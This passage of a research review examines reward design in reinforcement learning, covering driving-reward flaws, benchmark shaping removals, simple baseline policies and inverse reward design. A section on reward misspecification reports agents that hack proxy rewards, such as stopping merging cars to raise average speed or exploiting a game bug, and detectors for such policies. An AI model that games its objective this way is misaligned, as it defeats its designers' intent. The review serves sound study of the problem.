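| α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

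Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that two settings rank a pair of rewards in the same order about 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For example, the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] kept agents fed for about 47 steps per episode with γ at 0.8 and about six with γ at 0.99.

The discount results are harder to interpret than the others. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.5 shortens the agent's horizon from roughly 100 steps to two, which can change the best policy as well as how easy it is to learn. Some of the disagreement may come from the changed task rather than from overfitting. Changing the learning rate does not change the task, and the correlation in that case is still only 0.11.

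The most extreme examples also exaggerate the effect, because the team picked them out of many noisy results. In the first ten trials, one reward kept DDQN agents fed for about 46 steps per episode and A2C agents for almost none. In 30 new trials, DDQN agents stayed fed for about 28 steps and A2C agents for about three. The difference shrank by almost half but was still large and statistically significant.

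In 16 of 18 tests, the best reward for one setting beat the leading rewards from another. Both exceptions involved [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which ranked first at γ = 0.99 and did at least as well at γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 as the best rewards for those settings. This reward is the task metric multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05. Because every episode lasts 200 steps, it ranks policies exactly as the metric does.

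Of the 107 rewards, the metric itself worked best for both PPO and A2C, so participants who shaped their rewards in this task did not use the reward that carried over best. Even in this task, a different reward did about 40% better at the higher learning rate. The metric may also lose its advantage on harder tasks, where it can be too sparse to learn from.

*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) reports that the best reward weights and the best algorithm settings depend on each other, strongly for a weight on distance and more weakly for weights on velocity. A designer who perfects the reward before tuning the algorithm may therefore miss the best combination. Booth and colleagues point out that automated methods usually work in this order too.

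### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Professional researchers might catch mistakes before publication that students working for only an hour would miss. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for such mistakes in 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They chose ten for closer study and tried to reconstruct each specification in full.

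Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step. For the other nine, the team had to write to the authors. The eight teams that explained how they had designed their rewards had all used trial and error, adjusting the weights or terms until the trained policy was satisfactory.

Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks for a reward. Failing any of the first four indicates a flaw, while failing any of the last four is only a warning. Two of the warning checks concern outcomes that the reward leaves out, such as passenger comfort, and outcomes that it counts twice. The table gives the results for the other six checks.

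| Problem checked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Shaping that may change the best policy | 13 of 19 papers clearly shaped the reward, and two more arguably did |
| A crash earns more than staying parked | 7 of 9 rewards |
| The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Trained policies exploit a loophole | No catastrophic cases, one milder case |
| Design by trial and error | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
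| Incomplete description | 9 of 10 papers |

Eight of the ten papers studied closely used shaping. The shaping terms included rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, keeping away from other cars and not changing lanes. Each of these behaviours is usually good but sometimes bad, for example when a car should change lanes to avoid a pedestrian. None of the eight papers stated the shaping terms separately from the true reward or discussed whether they left the best policy unchanged.

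The second check compares a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well for half the route and then crashes. If a reward gives 1 per kilometre and −10 for a crash, and the route is 100 km long, the car that crashes gets 50 − 10 = 40 and the parked car gets 0. Seven of the nine rewards the team could evaluate wrongly ranked the crash above staying parked.

The other two failed the third check, which asks how many crashes a reward would accept in exchange for completed trips. If $G$ is the return and $p$ is the share of trips that succeed, driving and staying parked are equally good when

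$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

For example, if success returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50, then $p$ is 5/6. Driving then has a higher average return than staying parked if the car completes more than five trips for every crash. On a 10 km route, that means one crash every 55 km, counting 5 km for the trip that ends in the crash. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would favor driving over staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the team's estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

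Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic crash penalty can teach an unskilled agent never to move. They suggest writing the true penalty into the task specification, but starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the policy improves.

These checks examine the reward as written, not how the trained cars drove. The team added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all of the papers used discounting in training. One paper was about a racing video game, where ordinary safety standards don't apply. The errors are still in the specification, so a better algorithm wouldn't fix them.

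Knox and colleagues suspect that they found no catastrophic loopholes because designers had already noticed and removed them during trial and error. If so, trial and error only catches errors that show up in a trained policy's behaviour. For example, a designer who never compares a crash with a parked car has no reason to notice that the reward ranks them wrongly.

The team consider trial and error appropriate for tuning a shaping term that the designer keeps separate from the true reward. They also accept it when the designer changes their mind about what the task should be after watching an agent.

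Later work describes similar problems. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that driving rewards are still often poorly formulated, lack standardisation and ignore the driving context. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, write that even experts commonly design rewards by trial and error. They propose a fixed procedure instead. The designer lists the task's basic objectives, chooses measurable outcomes for them and sets the weights by judging which of two outcomes is better. They show that the number of comparisons needed grows only slightly faster than the number of reward terms.

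### Scoring a reward against human preferences

Comparing a crash with a parked car is a test that designers can run before any training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several trajectories, which are records of what an agent did during an attempt, and a program ranks the same ones by their return. The coefficient measures how well the rankings agree:

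$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs tied only for the person. The score is the rank correlation that Booth and colleagues used, and it runs from −1 to 1. In tasks without a fixed end, adding a potential-based bonus doesn't change the score if the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

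The person can also rank gambles. With the returns from the driving example, a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, whereas most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The score depends on which examples the person ranks. With only success, parking and a crash, the coefficient would have been 1 and would not have revealed the flaw.

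In a 2025 study described in the same paper, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of existing rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They saw 12 trajectories that a supposed domain expert had ranked, and in some rounds they also saw each reward's coefficient. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the rankings. Their mental workload ratings fell from 3.19 to below 2 on a seven-point scale.

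The expert's ranking came from the task metric, so the coefficient was a good indicator of which reward was better. The study shows that people can use an accurate score, but it can't show that a real expert's rankings would be as accurate, or that the score helps someone write a reward from scratch.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested a more realistic version of the task. Another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. All 11 could see the return that their weights gave to each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

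The team then trained agents on each participant's final reward. Agents landed on the target in 63% of attempts in the group that saw the coefficient and 20% in the group that didn't. The difference was statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.042), but the sample was very small. The second group's standard error was also 20 percentage points, which with five participants implies that one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never. A second working reward would have raised that group's average to about 40%.

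The rewards from participants who saw the coefficient also performed worse than the one that comes with Lunar Lander, under which agents landed on the target every time. When Muslimani and colleagues had a program fit the weights directly to the expert's 148 judgments, agents landed on the target 70% of the time. That was not significantly better than the result for participants who had seen the coefficient, but no one had to tune the weights by hand.

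### How much time the work takes

Few studies measure the labour directly. In the Hungry Thirsty study of the coefficient, participants took about 11 minutes to choose without the score and about six with it. The difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the comparison excluded the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, also measured designers' effort, in a grid task and in motion planning for a robot arm with seven joints. They compared writing a single reward for all environments with writing a separate reward for each one and letting a program infer what the rewards had in common. Like inverse reward design, the second method treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a full statement of it.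 Writing separate rewards was faster and easier and gave better solutions, especially when the problem could be split into simpler parts. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in making one reward work in every environment, which many of Booth and colleagues' participants failed to do.

In the Lunar Lander study, participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, without training an agent between changes. Most designers in Booth and colleagues' survey judge a reward by watching a trained agent, so each revision takes much longer. Fifty revisions would take about 17 hours of computing if each run took the twenty minutes that Rudin and colleagues needed to train ANYmal, and seven weeks if each run took a day. Designers would probably try fewer rewards when each test takes this long, and automated reward search is partly an attempt to relieve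 them of this work. But none of these studies recorded how many hours practitioners spend on specifications in a real project, or how that compares with the time they spend on algorithms, simulators and hardware.

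## Experiments that remove the hand-made help from simulated benchmarks

Without records of how long specifications take to write, researchers can still judge how much this work matters by undoing it and seeing how much worse agents perform. They can do this with simulated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing learning algorithms. Researchers with a new algorithm normally download the tasks, use them unchanged and report the algorithm's score.

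The designers of a simulated benchmark have already chosen observations, actions, a reward, starting states and ending rules that suit a standard algorithm. This makes the benchmark easier than it looks, because an engineer with a new robot has to make all of these choices before the same algorithm is useful.

### Removing one part at a time

Park and colleagues measured this effect on three tasks from IsaacGymEnvs, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In AllegroHand, a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation. In Humanoid, a two-legged figure runs forward. In Anymal, a four-legged robot follows a commanded velocity. For each task, Park and colleagues trained a policy on the benchmark as distributed, then trained others with only one part of the benchmark replaced by its unshaped version.

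The unshaped versions used the settings listed earlier beside ANYmal's: the true objective, the full simulator state, raw motor torques, one nominal starting pose and only a time limit. If a task had goals, its unshaped version had just one. The help this removed differed between tasks. For the hand and ANYmal, raw torques replaced joint targets, but the humanoid's policy already output torques, so the change removed only the benchmark's scaling of them.

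Every policy was tested in a fully unshaped environment, so it couldn't score well just by collecting the extra rewards it had trained on. Each policy presumably kept the observations and actions it had trained with, since it couldn't run with any others. Higher scores are better, and each task has its own scale.

| Training condition | AllegroHand | Humanoid | Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark as distributed | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
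| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Raw actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Raw observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Single starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Single goal | 141,155 | no goals | −2,516 |

Fourteen of the 17 removals lowered the score. Switching to a sparse reward, raw actions or raw observations lowered it in all three tasks, but the reward wasn't always the part that mattered most. The humanoid kept 69% of its score with a sparse reward, less than 1% with raw actions and none with raw observations.

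The other three removals raised the score. The hand did 3.6 times better after training on a single goal. Its test also had a single goal, so this policy had probably practised exactly what the test required, while the standard policy had divided its training among many goals. ANYmal's test also had a single goal, but ANYmal did far worse after training on only one. Practising a range of commands may have let it learn easy ones before hard ones.

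ANYmal also did slightly better from a single starting state, and its score did not drop without early termination. Park and colleagues write that early termination significantly improved training in all three tasks, but their results support this only for the hand and the humanoid. They report one score per condition and no variation across repeated runs, so a two-point difference means little. The collapses to zero are harder to attribute to chance, although a single run can also fail through bad luck.

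A large drop in performance doesn't mean that the missing part took long to write. For the humanoid, removing the help with actions meant removing the multipliers that scale them. Without them, a policy whose outputs are around 1 commands about one newton-metre at each joint, far too little to move a human-sized leg. An engineer could write these multipliers in minutes, whereas ANYmal's reward weights needed repeated tuning. The experiment measures how much agents depend on each choice, but the bottleneck claim is also about how much labour each choice takes.

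A score of zero also doesn't show that the task is unsolvable without that part. Park and colleagues left the other parts and the standard algorithm, PPO, unchanged, although the benchmark's designers had chosen them to work with the original part. An engineer who started from raw torques would probably have chosen different reward weights too. The parts interact so strongly that a search that improves them one at a time can get stuck.

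### Earlier experiments on single choices

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) had already varied some of these parts in *Learning to Locomote*. They trained simulated walkers with the TD3 algorithm, changing one choice at a time and averaging ten runs for each setting.

The benchmark started every episode with the joints within 0.1 radians of a standard pose. A two-legged walker trained this way scored 2,459 from the same starts. When episodes began with joint angles drawn from 30% of each joint's range, its score fell to 644, while a walker trained on those wider starts scored 2,359. The narrow starts made the task easier to learn but left the policy unable to cope with unfamiliar poses. A simulated cheetah trained on narrow starts did about as well from the widest starts as a cheetah trained on the widest starts, perhaps because it settles into a stable position after a fall.

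For actions, Reda and colleagues found roughly the opposite of what Park and colleagues later found. Policies that output joint targets often learned faster at first than policies that output torques, but they could end up with lower scores. A fixed set of joint targets holds the robot upright, so an agent easily learns to stand still and collect the bonus for not falling. Reda and colleagues also point out that the benchmarks' designers had designed the rewards and starting states for torque control. In ANYmal's benchmark, which used joint targets, switching to torques hurt performance. An action space may therefore look better in an experiment partly because the rest of the benchmark suits it.

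How long each action lasted also mattered. The two-legged walker learned best when it chose a new action at every control step, a four-legged robot when it held each action for two steps, and the humanoid when it held each for three or four. Small changes to the observations had less effect. Removing the signals for contact with the ground hurt the four-legged robot but made no difference to three others. Removing those signals is a much smaller change than replacing every selected observation with the raw simulator state.

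Reda and colleagues trained the walker with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step for staying upright, then tested it without any bonus. It did best after training with a bonus of 1, the value the benchmark uses. After training with no bonus it fell forward, and after training with a bonus of 5 it balanced without taking a step.

Time limits cause a different problem, because an agent may not be able to tell when one is approaching. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an agent that can stay in place for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, and each later step in the trap gives −1. The best policy is to jump on the last step, but an agent that doesn't observe the remaining time can't tell which step is last, so the best it can do is never jump.

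If the limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues add the remaining time to the observation. If it exists only to give the agent varied experience during training, they leave the observation alone and change the value that the agent learns to predict after each step:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended the episode} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit} \end{cases}$$

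Here $r$ is the reward for the step, and $\hat v(s')$ is the agent's estimate of the discounted rewards that would follow from the next state $s'$. Rudin and colleagues handled ANYmal's time limit the same way.

The two treatments produced different behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When Hopper could observe the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain distance, which makes sense in a race but not when the robot has to keep going. With the corrected target, a Hopper trained in episodes of 200 steps could keep hopping for at least a million steps. Standard benchmarks treated the time limit as a true ending by default, so researchers who used them unchanged were training on a flawed specification. Reda and colleagues found that the correction also helped TD3, especially with robots that often reached the limit.

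An agent that fails to learn from a sparse reward may also succeed with a different time limit. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines tasks where an agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. The time limit strongly affected how often an untrained policy reached the goal by accident in 20,000 steps, and agents with more of these early hits learned better. The paper recommends tuning the time limit like any other setting.

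*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020) used the term "environment shaping" more narrowly, for helpful changes to the starting state or to how the world behaves, as an alternative to adding rewards. In one of its grid tasks, an agent has to pick up an axe and catch a deer that moves away from it. The shaped version adds easy deer that walk towards the agent. Once the agent has caught those, only the difficult ones remain, so the task gets harder without anyone scheduling it.

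The agents learned in one continuous run without being reset to a starting state, and they received a reward only for completing the task. Co-Reyes and colleagues always tested them in the original world. Agents trained in shaped worlds did better there than agents that received extra rewards for approaching the next object, because badly chosen rewards led agents towards the wrong behaviour. Making the world change more at random also helped, and in one comparison it raised the share of test tasks solved from 0% to 70%, but too much randomness made learning harder.

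Park and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that early termination helps. Its closest comparison is between agents that did and didn't return to a starting state after completing the task or after 200 steps. Returning helped, but the experiment didn't test ending an episode when the agent fails.

### Very simple policies with high scores

A very simple policy should do badly at a task that requires sophisticated control. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, using six tasks from Gym, a widely used benchmark collection. They trained linear policies, in which each motor torque is a weighted sum of the observations plus a constant. The linear policy for the humanoid scored 6,440, against a published 6,482 for a neural network. A slightly richer policy, which first passed the observations through fixed random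 sine functions, beat the published network results on five of the six tasks.

The two-legged walker could walk well from an upright start, but a small push made it fall, and it couldn't get up. Rajeswaran and colleagues blamed the narrow range of starting states and the rules for ending an episode, because under these conditions a policy only has to work along one familiar path.

Rajeswaran and colleagues then made the tasks harder. The walker started some episodes lying on the ground, and a fall no longer ended the episode. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but with a less efficient gait than the richer policies. The best of these used 500 sine functions and did better than a neural network. Removing the help therefore showed the limits of the linear policy, but not that a network was needed. The researchers had also changed the reward to suit the harder tasks, for example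 by penalising the walker when its body was at the wrong height, so they replaced some of the hand-made help they had removed.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, simplified the learning algorithm as well. They stored a linear policy as a matrix $M$ of weights. The algorithm adds a random change $\delta_k$ to the weights, runs an episode, then subtracts the same change and runs another. After $N$ such pairs, it moves the weights towards the changes that earned more:

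$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[r(M+\nu\delta_k) - r(M-\nu\delta_k)\big]\,\delta_k$$

Here $r$ is the total reward for an episode, $\nu$ sets the size of the changes, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards collected in that round. With two refinements, including putting the observations on a common scale, this method found linear policies that scored over 11,500 on the humanoid, the highest published result at the time.

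However, the humanoid's scores are misleading because it receives 5 points for every step it stays upright. Standing still for a full episode of 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000 points, and falling forward at the very end brings the total to somewhat more than 5,000. Earlier papers had used 2,500 or 5,280 as thresholds for success, so a motionless humanoid would pass the lower one. Mania and colleagues set their threshold at 6,000.

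Mania and colleagues also had to subtract this bonus during training, because with it their method kept finding policies that stood still. Reda and colleagues' walker failed to learn without a bonus. The two studies used different simulators and robots, but they suggest that the same reward term can help one algorithm and hinder another. Mania and colleagues' algorithm was also still unreliable, since in 100 runs per task with different random seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% of the time on the two-legged walker.

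Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, went further and removed the observations from the policy. Each joint $i$ follows a repeating wave, whatever happens to the robot:

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin\big(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i\big) + b_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the target position of the joint, $a_i$ is the size of the swing, $b_i$ is its centre and $\varphi_i$ sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at a different speed in each half of the cycle. A controller turns the target positions into torques. An optimiser tunes about a dozen numbers by comparing the total rewards of whole episodes. For a swimming robot with two joints, it tunes only three.

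The table gives mean scores over ten runs of a million steps each. SAC and PPO are standard algorithms that train neural networks.

| Task | SAC | PPO | Repeating waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 1,235 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 2,400 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,241 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 356 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 1,817 | 1,508 |

The waves scored higher than PPO on three of the five tasks but higher than SAC only on Swimmer. PPO has the same score and standard error on Hopper and Walker, so one pair of figures is probably a copying mistake.

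A policy without observations can't recover from a push, so these results suggest that the benchmarks rarely require recovery. But the waves also contain hand-made help. Raffin and colleagues knew that walking is periodic, chose a range for each number and set the strength of the controller separately for each task. They argue that with general-purpose neural networks, designers instead have to put their knowledge of the task into the reward and the actions.

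### What has changed in newer benchmarks

The older tasks are still in use. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the 2026 benchmark of automated reward search, includes the fifth version of the Gym tasks. The reward distributed with Hopper still combines forward speed, a penalty for effort and a bonus for staying upright.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* scores locomotion policies by how far they move forward, with a random policy scoring 0, so a robot can't score well by standing still and collecting the bonus. The benchmark also withholds the hand-made reward distributed with each task from the programs that write new ones, but it leaves the rest of the task as its authors designed it.

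Newer simulated benchmarks are harder but still include hand-made help. In HumanoidBench (2024), a human-shaped robot has to walk or crawl, and the walking reward multiplies terms for upright posture, a speed of 1 m/s and low effort. Scripted policies that hop backwards or rock in place can also score well on such rewards. Assistax (2025) includes tasks such as feeding a person or scratching an itch, and its rewards depend on distance to the target, orientation, speed and contact force.

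Park and colleagues proposed the more direct change of distributing tasks in unshaped form, with a human-shaped version for comparison. They released modified IsaacGymEnvs tasks in which a program can rewrite the reward, observations, actions and other parts. Success on the unshaped versions, unlike success on the usual ones, suggests that an algorithm will need less manual work on a new robot.

### Whether stronger learners need less help

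Park and colleagues used only PPO in their removal experiment, so a better algorithm might have needed much less help. In that case, research on algorithms could ease the bottleneck without anyone automating specifications. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and list better algorithms as one way to solve unshaped tasks. Sorg and colleagues' worm experiment is consistent with this possibility, since a modified reward stopped helping once an agent could plan eight steps ahead.

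An appendix to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* supports the objection for robot tasks. The benchmark includes ten tasks in which a simulated arm opens drawers, presses buttons and moves objects. The team trained these policies with PPO at its default settings because a stronger learner solves several of the tasks "under almost any reasonable reward", which would hide the differences between rewards. The paper gives no figures for this claim, and someone still has to write a reasonable reward. But the claim implies that how much reward design matters in such comparisons depends partly on the deliberate choice of a weaker learner.

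The choice of algorithm can greatly affect scores even when the specification stays the same. In Raffin and colleagues' results, SAC scored nearly six times as much as PPO on both Ant and HalfCheetah. However, each algorithm had a million steps, far fewer than engineers now use with PPO. If the 4,096 simulated robots that Rudin and colleagues ran at once shared a million steps, each would walk for less than five seconds. SAC's advantage might be much smaller with more data.

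Varied training conditions can also replace some of the reward design. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained simulated bodies on many kinds of terrain and obstacles with a simple reward based on forward progress. The agents learned to run, jump, crouch and turn without separate rewards for each skill, which suggests that complex movement does not require a complex reward. But the team still had to design the terrain, so some of the design work moved from the reward to the environment.

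Better exploration isn't always enough for an agent to learn from sparse rewards. Co-Reyes and colleagues gave an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, a standard remedy, but the agent still struggled with a task that required collecting wood and metal from workers and combining them into an axe. Agents could learn the task when the workers approached them early in training, or when the workers moved more randomly.

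Testing the objection properly would mean repeating the removals with learners of different strength to see whether stronger ones lose less performance, which Park and colleagues didn't do. The result would probably depend on why each part was there. A stronger learner should help with the standing humanoid, for example. A humanoid that walks collects the same bonus as one that stands still and earns more for moving forward, so walking was always the better policy under that reward, but Mania and colleagues' algorithm failed to find it while the bonus was in place.

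A stronger learner can't fix a specification that ranks the wrong policy first. Raffin and colleagues trained a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints and rewarded it only for the distance it covered. The simulation included the springs but not the motors' dynamics.

| Policy | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained with SAC | 0.81 | 0.04 |
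| Repeating waves | 0.55 | 0.36 |

SAC found the faster policy in simulation without extra reward terms, as the objection predicts. But that policy sent rapid, jerky commands that the real robot couldn't follow and that could have damaged its motors. To rank the smoother policy first, the designer would have had to penalise jerky motion, model the motors or restrict the actions, as Raffin and colleagues did by using waves.

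## Experiments with rewards known to be wrong, and attempts to repair them

A designer who has only one reward can't measure how wrong it is. Researchers therefore specify the true objective themselves, train an agent on a flawed proxy reward, and score the agent on both. This shows how much damage training on an imperfect proxy does, which the unhackability theorems don't determine.

### What stronger agents do with a flawed reward

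*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), the founding study of this kind, used four simulated tasks. In the traffic task, the policy controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among cars that behave like human drivers. In the COVID task, the policy tightens, relaxes or keeps social distancing rules each day, based on test results rather than true infection numbers. In the glucose task, the policy chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river.

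The team wrote nine proxies with three kinds of error. A misweighted proxy gives the right considerations the wrong importance. An ontological error uses different considerations to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. A scope error measures the right thing in too small an area. For each proxy, the team trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest of which had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

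| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Larger networks lowered the true reward | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
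| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents did worse on the true objective, typically while scoring higher on the proxy. In four of those five cases, the behaviour changed abruptly at some network size. More capable agents did worse with one of the four misweighted proxies and three of the four ontological ones, but nine proxies are too few to establish that one kind of error is more dangerous.

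The clearest example comes from a highway where cars join from a ramp and the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and everyone slows to 25 m/s, the average is 25 m/s. If the ramp car stops and the other nine drive at 30 m/s, the average is 27 m/s, but the stopped car never arrives. Small networks learned to merge with only a slight disturbance to traffic, while larger ones learned to stop the self-driving cars. Someone who had tested only small networks would have seen a reasonable policy and had little warning of the change.

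Pan and colleagues varied capability in three other ways. When they trained Riverraid agents for longer on the misweighted proxy, the true reward rose at first and then fell, even though larger networks had done no harm with that proxy. When they let traffic agents choose accelerations more precisely, the proxy reward barely changed and the true reward fell. More testing in the COVID task, which gives the policy better information, had a similar but smaller effect. A proxy that seems harmless in one of these tests may therefore fail in another.

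Greater capability can also help. The Riverraid agents that lost points for shooting flew better as their networks grew. They fired less, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their game score rose as well. But some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level, which let them survive without shooting.

A weak correlation between the proxy and the true reward doesn't explain most of the failures. The team calculated this correlation over 30 attempts by each of two policies, one taken early in training and one taken when its proxy reward was highest. The correlation was negative only in the merging task with average speed as the proxy, and agents exploited the proxy in other tasks where the correlation was clearly positive. The correlation was also lower for trained policies than for early ones, so a designer who tests a proxy on an untrained agent's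 behaviour may overestimate how well it tracks the true reward.

The team then tested whether programs could detect harmful policies without access to the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy of moderate quality. Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic bottleneck but 45.2% on the COVID task, and each of the three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks. This kind of comparison is limited because a policy that acts differently from a mediocre one may be better rather than harmful.

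### How far the result carries

The researchers chose these proxies to study reward hacking, so five in nine isn't an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. The "true" objectives are also debatable. In the COVID task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored worse on the true reward only because that reward included a political penalty for restricting people before an outbreak was visible. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced health risk but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units.

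*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the same glucose simulator but swaps the two objectives, making cost the proxy and health the true reward. A policy that spends more to keep the patient healthier therefore counts as a failure in one study and a success in the other. Both studies show that maximising one objective can damage another, but neither can establish which objective the designer should have chosen.

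The later study again found reward hacking in the traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks, with a shorter training schedule. It also found that the starting policy can affect whether an agent exploits a wrong reward. In a fourth task, an agent has to water tomatoes in a small grid, and the proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered. The agent exploited the sprinkler when training started from a random policy, but not when it started from a policy that already watered some of the tomatoes.

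### Treating a written reward as evidence

If designers can't avoid mistakes, an agent could take its reward less literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass and doesn't think about lava. Her reward is good evidence of how she wants the robot to treat grass but no evidence of how she wants it to treat lava, even though the formula will still return a number if the robot encounters lava.

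Their method turns this idea into a calculation. It assumes that the reward for a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum of features, $w^\top \phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on each kind of ground. The designer has written the weights $\tilde w$, and the robot has to infer the true weights $w$. It first works out how it would behave under $\tilde w$ in the training environment $\tilde M$, and records the average feature counts $\tilde\phi$ that would result. It then assumes that designers are more likely to write rewards whose behaviour in training is truly good:

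$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)$$

A larger β means more confidence in the designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the robot's belief before it sees the written reward, and $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Calculating $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly would require planning a route under each one, so the experiments used approximations. One treats the behaviour in training as though the designer had demonstrated it β times.

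The training map has no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every possible reward. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the calculation, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as before. The written reward does narrow down the plausible weights for grass and dirt.

The robot must then choose a route despite this uncertainty. Suppose each dirt square gives a reward of −1, and the plausible rewards for a lava square are −10, 0 and 10. A direct route crosses three dirt squares and two lava squares, while a detour crosses nine dirt squares. The average reward for lava is 0, so a robot that maximises average reward takes the direct route, which averages −3 compared with −9 for the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. That is the detour, because its total is always −9, while the direct route's could be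 as low as −23.

In worst-case planning, unlike in ordinary planning, adding a constant to the features can change the robot's choice, so the designer has to set a zero point. In the team's tests, the robot's average behaviour in training worked best as the zero point.

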